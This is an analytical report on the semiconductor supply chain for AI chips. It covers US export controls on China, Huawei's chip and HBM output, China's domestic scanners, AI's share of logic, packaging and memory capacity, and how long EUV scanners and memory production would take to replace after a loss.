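Export controls partly test what a state can achieve by withholding a bottleneck's output. The first Trump administration began restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and the Biden administration extended the restrictions and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar ones. ASML cannot sell EUV scanners to Chinese chipmakers. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and in December 2024 it restricted HBM exports.

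Without EUV, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to print its finest layers in several passes with DUV machines. This method got it to 7-nanometer chips in 2022, which was further than many experts expected. But Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei chose much smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, than for the previous model. It probably did so because a large die is more likely to contain a defect, which matters more on an immature process. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

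The HBM restriction took longer to limit production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as Huawei's bottleneck in September 2025. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies that year, enough for 750,000 chips at two dies each, but that a shortage of HBM would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced about 800,000 chips in 2025. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled logic wafers and large amounts of foreign HBM in 2024 and 2025, and used much of this reserve to keep production going.

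Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. Its median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which it groups by the memory they use.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six would have Chinese HBM. Half would have no HBM at all, and Huawei designed these chips to work around the shortage. They move data half as fast as the previous model, so they are meant mainly for reading a user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing the answer.

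Nvidia would make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, four times as many as Huawei, and each would be nearly seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's total output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's most favorable case for Huawei gives 6 percent. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a figure of under 1 percent, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

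In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (CFR, December 2025), McGuire takes such numbers as proof that the controls work. McGuire deliberately assumed that Huawei would make more chips than most forecasts predict, two million in 2026, and still estimated its total computing power at only 4 percent of Nvidia's. The conclusion is plausible, though the controls don't account for the whole gap. SMIC's lower transistor density directly accounts for a factor of about two in computing power per chip. Die size, chip design and power consumption account for the rest of the per-chip difference, and the controls explain only part of that remainder. The case is stronger for HBM, because the breakdown by memory source shows how few chips Huawei could have finished as designed with Chinese HBM alone.

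The controls slowed the growth of Huawei's chip production, but the number of chips it made still nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. This would disappoint a state that wanted to stop a rival's AI, not just stay ahead of it.

### China's own scanners and memory

How long the controls remain useful depends on when China can make these things itself. It has EUV prototypes, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that China's prototype scanner had not yet made any chips. Huawei had reportedly aimed for 5-nanometer production with EUV in 2026 and volume manufacturing in 2027.

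In October a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Commercial scanners use sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source prints wafers more slowly. A scanner also needs mirrors and positioning systems that are just as hard to make as the light source. South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile.

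China is further along with the older DUV technology. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV scanners in 2026. SMIC needs these machines for its multiple-pass method, so a reliable domestic supply would protect China's existing production. But James puts the planned output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The leading Chinese model also contains lenses that ZEISS sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation described by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, so China still depends on a German supplier.

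China is catching up fastest in memory. CXMT, its leading DRAM maker, had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in late October the company was preparing to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those rates CXMT has to process between two and four times as much silicon as SK Hynix for each working unit. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to China's memory shortage. A company with access to foreign HBM would hardly choose to waste so much of its output, so the start of production is a sign both of progress and of how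 much the restriction hurts.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name but did not say who had made it. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high, unless the unnamed supplier is Chinese and larger than it appears.

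### How long the leverage lasts

Pham and Scholten think that export controls reduce the leverage they depend on. The threat of losing a supplier restrains China only while it still has that supplier. Once controls have forced China to find a replacement, it would have less to lose by invading Taiwan. Reshoring, or bringing chip production back to the United States, has a similar effect, because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it made all its own chips. Although each policy makes sense by itself, together they weaken the mutual dependence that discourages war.

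They would therefore limit controls to technology with direct military uses, state what China could do to have them lifted, and coordinate closely with Europe, whose companies hold several of the bottlenecks. They object to rebuilding the whole chain within one country, but not to TSMC's factory in Arizona, because it relies on the same network of foreign suppliers.

China does appear to be replacing foreign suppliers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that Chinese companies buy more domestic chips partly as insurance against new restrictions. China now has about half of the world's capacity for making older types of chip, after expanding four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025. But this expansion began years before the broad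 export controls of 2022, so the controls can at most have accelerated it. For AI chips, CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of the domestic market in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. But Nvidia can barely enter the Chinese market, so Chinese companies could gain a larger share of it and still supply very little of the world's computing power.

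The leverage from these bottlenecks is likely to fade at different rates. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, well below the nearly 4 percent it reaches in 2026 with the help of stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory. China could thus close most of the memory gap and still remain far behind because of its weaker processors. The HBM restriction might lose much of its value within a few years, whereas the EUV restriction should keep its value until at least 2030.

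Whether the leverage lasts long enough depends on when the dangers arise. Pham and Scholten assume that the risk of war over Taiwan is spread over many years, and they accept that someone who expects the danger soon might prefer a technological lead now. Someone who expects the contest over superintelligence to end before 2030 might also prefer a lead now, since leverage that wears out in the 2030s would have lasted long enough.

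A more serious problem for that person is that a cutoff takes effect slowly. Huawei was still building accelerators from stockpiled Samsung HBM more than a year after the December 2024 restriction. Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that export controls look weak in the short term but strong in the long term. At first China can concentrate stockpiled, smuggled and domestic chips in a few data centers large enough to match the leading American training runs. This stops working when a single model needs millions of chips, which Harithas expects around 2030.

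An export control, like the loss of a factory, reduces the flow of new chips but leaves installed compute untouched. It may take effect even more slowly, because buyers often see it coming and stock up, and because some goods get through. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

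A government can also change its policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case licenses. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated that up to a million H200s could be exported. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's output for 2026. They would also contain HBM3E, which China is not allowed to buy separately. Actual sales seem to have been much smaller. By mid-2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia's chief executive has put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

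A control is useful in bargaining because it can be relaxed, while destroying a factory leaves nothing to trade. But a rival that expects the policy to change every year has less reason to make concessions, and if it also expects the restrictions to return, it will keep building its own supply. Pham and Scholten criticize American policy as broad enough to drive China toward self-sufficiency and too inconsistent to gain much time.

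Chinese self-sufficiency would mean lost bargaining power and also a China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan. Chinese AI still benefits from ASML's DUV scanners, German lenses, smuggled HBM and the prospect of buying Nvidia chips, all of which such a war would put at risk. As China replaces them, it has less to lose from the destruction of an industry on which American AI would still depend.

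## How much of each industry serves AI, and what could take its place

When part of an industry's output disappears, AI developers can still get what they need if they can outbid enough other customers for the rest. Makers of phones and computers buy most leading-edge logic wafers, so AI companies have many customers they could outbid, but hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS packaging. The effect of a loss depends on how much of the industry's output goes to AI and whether AI developers can find a substitute.

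### Who bought the output in 2025

Epoch AI's 2025 shares cover four American chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It put their combined share at over 90 percent for HBM and CoWoS and about 12 percent for leading-edge logic, meaning wafers from 3- to 5-nanometer processes. With a revised model, Epoch AI now puts the shares at about 90 percent for HBM, 87 percent for CoWoS and 10 percent for logic.

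No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI builds them up from other numbers. It starts with the number of chips each designer sold, which it infers mainly from financial reports, and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then works out what those chips consumed. For logic, the formula is:

wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield)

Yield is the fraction of products that work. Packaging yield matters because a failed package ruins the logic dies inside it. Similar formulas give the use of CoWoS and HBM.

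Epoch AI estimates the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, which is 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. If TSMC has 90 percent of the capacity, the worldwide total is about 445,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity. It measures HBM in dollars, and gets the 90 percent share by dividing the four designers' purchases of $31.5 billion by a total market of about $35 billion.

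Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle result becomes the estimate, and the spread of results shows how far off it might be. Other analysts' figures are close. For example, TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 69 percent.

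A simulation can't correct for what the model leaves out. Epoch AI doesn't track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei or several smaller designers of AI chips. Everything the four tracked companies did not buy goes into a category called "Other", which combines purchases by those designers with non-AI purchases, idle capacity and error. The makeup of "Other" would matter after a loss of capacity. Idle capacity would reduce the shortage, and AI companies could outbid customers outside AI, but outbidding another AI company would only pass the shortage to that company.

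The four designers' share of purchases can understate how much of an industry serves AI. They bought only about 66 percent of HBM in 2024, but HBM was already an AI product. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls took effect. Those stacks made up roughly half or more of the HBM that the four designers did not buy that quarter, and Huawei's AI chips were a major use for them. The designers' share rose to 90 percent in 2025 partly because China lost access.

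AI's share of CoWoS fell during 2025 as TSMC added capacity, from 99 percent in the first quarter to 83, 86 and 84 percent in the next three. The figure for the whole year was 87 percent. Epoch AI gave a figure of 80 to 85 percent when it launched its online explorer in May 2026, but that describes the last three quarters. The original estimate of over 90 percent was probably higher partly because it covered chips sold in 2025, some of which TSMC had packaged in late 2024, when capacity was tightest.

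### AI's growing share of logic wafers

The estimate for logic is going out of date fastest, because all the main families of AI chips are moving to 3 nanometers in 2026. In 2025, most of Nvidia's AI chips used 5-nanometer-family processes, and Apple probably bought more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI designers together. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

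These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis look only at 3-nanometer wafers and include the general-purpose processors and networking chips that AI data centers need. 3-nanometer wafers made up about 41 percent of all 3- to 5-nanometer wafers at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. With that mix, 60 percent of 3-nanometer output would be about a quarter of the 3- to 5-nanometer total, even before adding AI chips still made on the older process. AI's share of leading-edge logic has therefore probably more than doubled since 2025, though the broader definition accounts for some of the increase.

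Industry news is consistent with this. TechNode (2026) reported that TSMC raised its 3-nanometer capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not fill its orders. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reports that phone-chip designers were moving to 2 nanometers partly to escape the crowding at 3 nanometers.

AI may occupy roughly a quarter of the world's EUV scanners, based on figures in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI does not estimate this share. Patel said one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Printing them requires about two million EUV exposures, enough to occupy three and a half scanners for a year. Patel expected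 the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, which at the Rubin rate would occupy 70 of the 250 to 300 scanners in use worldwide. The true share could be lower, because many of the year's chips use older processes with fewer EUV layers, or higher, because other countries are building data centers too.

### What losing half the output would do

If AI companies could outbid everyone else, the effect of a loss would follow from a simple formula:

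share of AI demand met = (1 − share of output lost) ÷ AI share, up to a maximum of 100 percent

Suppose AI uses 12 of every 100 logic wafers and half the output is lost. Fifty wafers remain, so AI companies can still buy all 12 they need. That leaves 38 wafers for everyone else instead of 88, a cut of 57 percent. AI would run short only if more than 88 percent of the output were lost.

Now suppose AI uses 90 of every 100 CoWoS wafers. With half the capacity gone, AI companies can buy at most 50, so their supply falls by 44 percent even if all other customers get nothing. If TSMC cut every customer's supply by the same percentage, AI's supply would fall by half in both examples. The table applies the formula to the other estimates.

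| Input | AI share | Smallest possible fall in AI's supply if half the output is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic, 2025 | 12% | none |
| 3-nanometer logic, 2026 (forecast) | just under 60% | about 17% |
| CoWoS, last three quarters of 2025 | 80–85% | 38–41% |
| 3-nanometer logic, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 42% |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 44% |
| HBM, last quarter of 2025 | 97% | 48% |

AI companies could afford to outbid others for logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up only 13 to 14 percent of an AI chip's component cost, so doubling wafer prices would raise that cost by about a seventh. A phone maker with thin margins could hardly match their bids. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC already favors AI customers over consumer electronics companies when allocating its 3-nanometer wafers.

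Price alone would not decide who gets wafers, though. Patel doubts that TSMC would drop Apple altogether and expects Apple to get somewhat less than it orders. TSMC also likes to reserve wafers for businesses that grow steadily, such as general-purpose processors. After a major loss, governments might well claim wafers for defense or other essential uses. The zero in the table's first row is therefore a best case for AI.

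It also matters which half survives, because AI companies can outbid others only for wafers made with a process that works for their chips. If TSMC lost all its capacity, the remaining tenth of the world's capacity would belong mainly to Samsung and Intel, whose processes differ from TSMC's. Patel thinks that without Taiwan, the world might add only 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year at the end of the decade, instead of hundreds.

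### Other sources of logic

Diverting wafers from phones is the easiest substitution, because it takes no new factory and, where the AI chip already uses the same process, no new design. The resulting AI chips are as fast as any others, and phone buyers bear the loss. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips. That would add about 12 percent to the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year. The extra chips would also need HBM and packaging, so diverting wafers helps only when logic is the scarce input.

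AI companies could also turn to Samsung and Intel before a disaster forced them to. Tesla has ordered AI chips from both Samsung and TSMC, and Nvidia has one product made at Samsung. But a company that had designed its chip only for TSMC would have to adapt it to Samsung's or Intel's process, and Patel says chip design takes more than a year.

Older factories could also take the place of newer ones. According to figures discussed in Patel's interview, Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the much newer B100. Patel argues that the real gap is far wider because a large model runs on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. When serving two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, at 100 tokens a second, Nvidia's Blackwell generation outperforms its predecessor, Hopper, by a factor of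 about 20.

That comparison is weaker evidence against old factories than it looks, because Hopper and Blackwell come from the same family of processes, so most of the factor of 20 must come from better design and networking. A new 7-nanometer chip could copy some of these improvements, as Patel acknowledges, though not all. It would be slower and use more power, but a country that had lost its supply of leading-edge chips might still want it.

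The nearest substitute for an EUV scanner is one that someone else already owns. A chipmaker can print more AI wafers on its scanners by printing fewer for phones. The alternative is to do without EUV, as China's SMIC does, and accept a lower transistor density. Patel thinks a simple new technology is very unlikely to replace EUV by 2030.

### Other ways to package a chip

TSMC has sent some CoWoS work to outside packaging companies. Chiam and colleagues name ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor, which packaged Nvidia's H200 chips for China. Outsourcing the packaging need not make the chip slower, since the design stays the same.

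Intel's alternative, EMIB, joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees. Moving a chip from CoWoS to EMIB requires a new package layout and new tests, so EMIB can most quickly help companies that have already designed chips for it.

If AI uses 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and half of all capacity is lost, substitutes would have to replace 40 percent of the original capacity to keep AI fully supplied. At TSMC's late-2025 capacity of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, that is 26,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, nearly as much as TSMC added in all of 2025. Outside companies may not have that much to spare. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that TSMC's shortages were already pushing work to them by July 2026.

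TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS, uses large panels instead of round wafers. It is unlikely to help before the end of the decade, since Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report May 2026* (2026) puts mass production in the second half of 2029 at the earliest, after a delay from 2028.

### More HBM from ordinary memory lines

Almost all HBM is sold for AI, but the DRAM inside it is also used in many other products. Memory makers could respond to a loss of HBM by converting lines that serve phones and computers, but the converted lines would produce far fewer bits. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times with the new HBM4 generation.

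Their figures imply that replacing half the HBM supply would mean cutting shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices by half or more. Cutting them by a quarter would free DRAM with nearly 80 percent as many bits as a year's supply of HBM. But each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so those wafers would yield only 20 to 27 percent of a year's HBM. Replacing HBM this way would also take enough equipment to stack the extra dies, and Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that stacking lines are growing slowly.

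The reserve of ordinary memory may also be shrinking. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centers will use about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply a similar split, with about 28 percent of DRAM going to consumer devices. But Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, which would leave much more to divert. AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, so some of the memory data centers use is not available for conversion.

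Memory makers no longer have a strong price incentive to convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM, because the shortage has made ordinary DRAM about as profitable as HBM, or more so. HBM buyers would have to pay more to get extra production, and they seem likely to do so. TrendForce expects the price of HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027.

A converted line would not produce usable HBM immediately after its owner installed the stacking equipment. According to Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, Nvidia has to certify each supplier's HBM for each generation of chip, and a supplier that fails may have to wait for the next generation. By June 2026 Nvidia had certified all three large makers for HBM4. If one of them lost its plants, the other two would already have an approved product but would have to make more of it. SK Hynix would be the hardest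 to replace because it has an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the orders for Rubin.

A fourth large supplier is a more distant prospect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report by The Information that, at Nvidia's request, TSMC is drawing up plans to make 3D DRAM, a future type of DRAM that stacks memory cells vertically. Patel expects the industry to reach 3D DRAM around 2030.

### Chips that need less HBM

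Designers could also spread the available HBM over more chips. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 has 288, so the memory for two B300s would equip three B200s. Each chip could then hold less of a model and fewer conversations at a time, but this would only be a return to a recent design. High prices already encourage some similar savings. Counterpoint Research mentions reduced HBM specifications and customers reusing DRAM from older data centers.

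Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would reduce performance far more. By Patel's figures, one HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 millimeters of the processor's edge. DDR5 memory connected along the same length would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds up to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Slower memory can still be good enough for processing prompts, as in Huawei's chips without HBM.

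AI companies could get more out of the HBM they had, without new hardware, by serving answers more slowly. A chip that handles more requests at once produces more text in total, though each user waits longer. Patel guesses that Anthropic could cut the price of one of its models by a factor of four or five if it made the model half as fast. Patel says almost no customers want this, but they can currently buy something faster. A government trying to keep its AI services running after an attack would probably accept the delay.

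### How the tightest constraint has moved

Any ranking of these industries depends on the year. At the end of 2024, when packaging was the tightest constraint, the four designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The constraint moved to HBM in 2025 because TSMC added packaging lines and designers put much more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has more than three times as much HBM as the H100, which has 80 gigabytes. By the end of 2025 the four companies were taking 97 percent of the world's HBM.

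Observers disagreed about the next bottleneck. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues named 3-nanometer logic as one of the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest, and expected TSMC to run its lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. A few months later, Cortex Advisory blamed HBM and cited a forecast that the shortfall in CoWoS would narrow from 20 to 10 percent during 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3-nanometer wafers, 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS were all still scarce in September. By December, the chip company Broadcom was short of optical parts and circuit boards as well as wafers, according to EconoTimes (*Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*).

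These accounts can be reconciled, because several stages of production can be close to their limits at once. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of wafers, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. Other suppliers have the same reason not to expand far ahead of the rest. A serious loss at any stage near its limit would reduce the output of AI chips, unless AI companies could pass the shortage on to someone else.

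Chipmakers have long been able to shift logic capacity from phones and computers to AI, but Patel thinks there is almost none left to shift. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of 3-nanometer output still goes to other uses in 2026, so Patel's claim is too strong for that year. It fits their forecast for 2027 much better.

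Patel expects a shortage of factory space to limit chip production through 2027, and a shortage of EUV scanners to limit it by 2028 or 2029. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, already blames the toolmakers. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) describes Wei telling customers in December that TSMC had no extra wafers, with the heads of ASML and two other toolmakers in the room.

A government that ranked the three industries by AI share in 2025 would have put logic far below packaging. If the forecast for 2027 is right, half of TSMC's 3-nanometer output would matter to AI about as much as half of its CoWoS capacity. Phone makers would by then be buying many 2-nanometer wafers, which could become a new reserve for AI, but only for chips designed for that process. That reserve may not last, because Patel expects an AI company to be the first customer for A16, TSMC's next version of the 2-nanometer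 process.

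## How long scanners, packaging lines and memory plants take to replace

If AI companies can't pass a shortage on to other buyers, it lasts until someone rebuilds the missing capacity. Nobody has ever had to replace most of the world's EUV, packaging or HBM production, and accidents have tested recovery only on a smaller scale, so estimates have to start from how fast companies build in ordinary times. Rebuilding could be faster than that, because companies expanding in peacetime wait for permits and for signs that demand will last, and a government could shorten both delays in an emergency. It could also be slower, because those companies expand with their existing lines, staff and suppliers all at work, and after a serious loss they would have fewer of them.

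For a chip factory or a packaging line, a rough formula is:

replacement time ≈ the longer of (constructing the building, getting the machines) + installation and ramp-up + customer approval

Ramp-up is the period in which a new line goes from its first output to its full rate. Construction and machine orders can proceed at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts toward the replacement time. A company that already has an empty clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made, can skip most of the construction.

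### Building an EUV scanner and waiting for one

ASML can build a scanner much faster than a chipmaker can get one. In July 2026 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that a few quarters earlier a scanner had taken about 22 weeks from the start of clean-room production to shipping, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. He said ASML was working to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks. The company is shortening its tests and using its researchers' former clean-room space for production. Both figures exclude the months that suppliers spend on the mirrors and the laser.

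A shorter build time matters mostly because it raises output. The number of machines under construction at any moment equals the yearly output multiplied by the build time in years:

48 scanners a year × 22/52 ≈ 20 scanners under construction

If ASML finished each machine in 15.5 weeks, the same 20 places would produce about 67 a year. ASML would need about 25 places to produce 85 a year, and about 33 to produce 110. This calculation ignores differences between EUV models, but it helps explain how ASML can plan so much growth without new clean rooms.

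The table gives ASML's output of standard EUV scanners. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report. The later figures come from its July 2026 results and from its investor call the same day, which Benzinga published as *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Year | Standard EUV scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | sold |
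| 2026 | about 65 | expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study |

ASML also sold two scanners of the newer high-aperture type in 2024 and four in 2025. Output of the standard type barely changed between those years, then rose by nearly half in 2026. Capacity is growing faster than the number of machines because newer models print faster. Dassen told investors that the scanners ASML ships in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than those of 2026, with only 30 percent more machines. At that rate, nine scanners from 2027 would have about the same capacity as ten from 2026.

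Chipmakers wait more than a year for a scanner, The Next Web reports, and the wait has been growing. By July 2026 customers had booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV output through 2027, according to *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still thought then that the company could meet demand, but by October he no longer did, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

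Some accounts of the order book overstate the wait. Fouquet described heavy orders for 2028 but only "strong interest" in ordering for 2029 and sometimes 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). Customers who ask about 2030 may want to secure machines for factories they have yet to build, so their questions don't prove that a company in urgent need would have to wait four years.

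How long such a company would wait depends largely on whether other customers let it go first. Suppose chipmakers lost 70 scanners, roughly the number that AI production may have occupied in 2026. At the rate planned for 2027, ASML would build 70 in about ten months. If every other customer gave up its place, the chipmakers could replace all 70 in that time, plus installation. If they received only a third of ASML's output, they would need two and a half years. The other customers have contracts and expansion plans, and new ones are joining them, such as Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is building to supply SpaceX and Tesla. Governments would probably decide who went first.

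Chipmakers can shorten the wait by buying upgrades that make their remaining scanners faster. ASML sold so many of these upgrades in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue shifted from new machines to machines already in use. Used machines would add little, because ASML sold 17 used lithography systems of all types in the first half of 2026, compared with 153 new ones.

After a scanner is delivered, it takes over a year for a new production line to start selling chips, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Added to the wait for the machine, that makes more than two years from order to finished product. A factory that only had to replace a scanner of a model it already used would presumably be faster, since its engineers would already have a working process.

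### Why optics and lasers limit scanner output

ASML assembles its scanners from modules that other companies make, so it can't ship more machines than its suppliers can equip. James reported in July 2026 that, according to ASML's annual report for 2025, ZEISS's capacity limits ASML's output. Each scanner needs a full set of mirrors from ZEISS and its own laser from TRUMPF. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) reports that the laser has 450,000 parts and takes about ten weeks to assemble.

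A supplier can work on many mirrors or lasers at once, so long production times do not by themselves limit output. Output is limited by the supplier's space, equipment and trained staff, which it has to plan years ahead. ZEISS broke ground on a large expansion in May 2022, before the generative AI boom began. Evertiq reported in August 2026 that ZEISS had moved into the first new building, an office building, in July. The project will eventually add about 25,000 square meters for production and related work. The optics that ZEISS delivered in 2026 therefore came largely from capacity it had planned when few people expected today's demand for AI chips.

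A supplier also takes a commercial risk when it builds ahead of orders. TRUMPF's EUV business brought in €724 million in the year to June 2025, about a sixth of the company's sales. TRUMPF's operating profit fell that year from €501 million to €59 million because its other markets were weak. A production line for EUV lasers has only one customer, so if ASML's orders fell, TRUMPF could not sell the output elsewhere. Firm orders several years ahead reduce that risk, which is one reason ASML's longer order book may help its suppliers grow faster than in the past.

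ASML's suppliers have already shown some flexibility. ASML raised its output of standard scanners from 44 to about 65 in a year, which required the supply of optics and lasers to keep up, either from new production or from stock. ZEISS's four years reflects the pace of a normal building project and is a poor guide to how much more a supplier can produce in its existing buildings.

### Rebuilding the ability to make scanners

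Build times and order books reflect ASML and its suppliers working normally, so they can't be used to estimate how long the industry itself would take to recover from a loss that stopped production altogether.

People sometimes estimate how long EUV scanners would take to replace from how long the technology took to develop. TRUMPF says its part of the technology took more than 40 years of research, and more than 20 years of work with ASML to make it ready for industry (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*). ZEISS puts its own effort at more than 25 years, and says the newest generation of optics alone took around ten million working hours (*High-NA-EUV*), which is more than 6,000 person-years at 1,600 hours a year.

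These figures are for inventing the scanners, and rebuilding them would be much quicker. Much of the time went into finding out what worked, including which wavelength to use and how to make enough light. An industry that has built hundreds of scanners would not have to repeat those discoveries, because it has designs, suppliers' specifications and long experience of running the machines.

The South Korean specialists who doubt that China can develop a viable scanner within a decade are judging a newcomer that has to work without ASML's designs and largely without its suppliers. For the existing industry, a decade is therefore better read as a high estimate than as a likely one.

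Construction time sets the low end of the estimate. ASML began building a second large campus in September 2026 but apparently doesn't expect much from it before 2029, since Fouquet told investors in July that all the growth planned or under study through 2028 would come from existing clean rooms. An emergency program might construct buildings in two years, where ZEISS took four. The industry would then have to equip them, make the first mirrors, and assemble and test the first machines. About three years is therefore a plausible low estimate, assuming a good part of the supply chain is still working.

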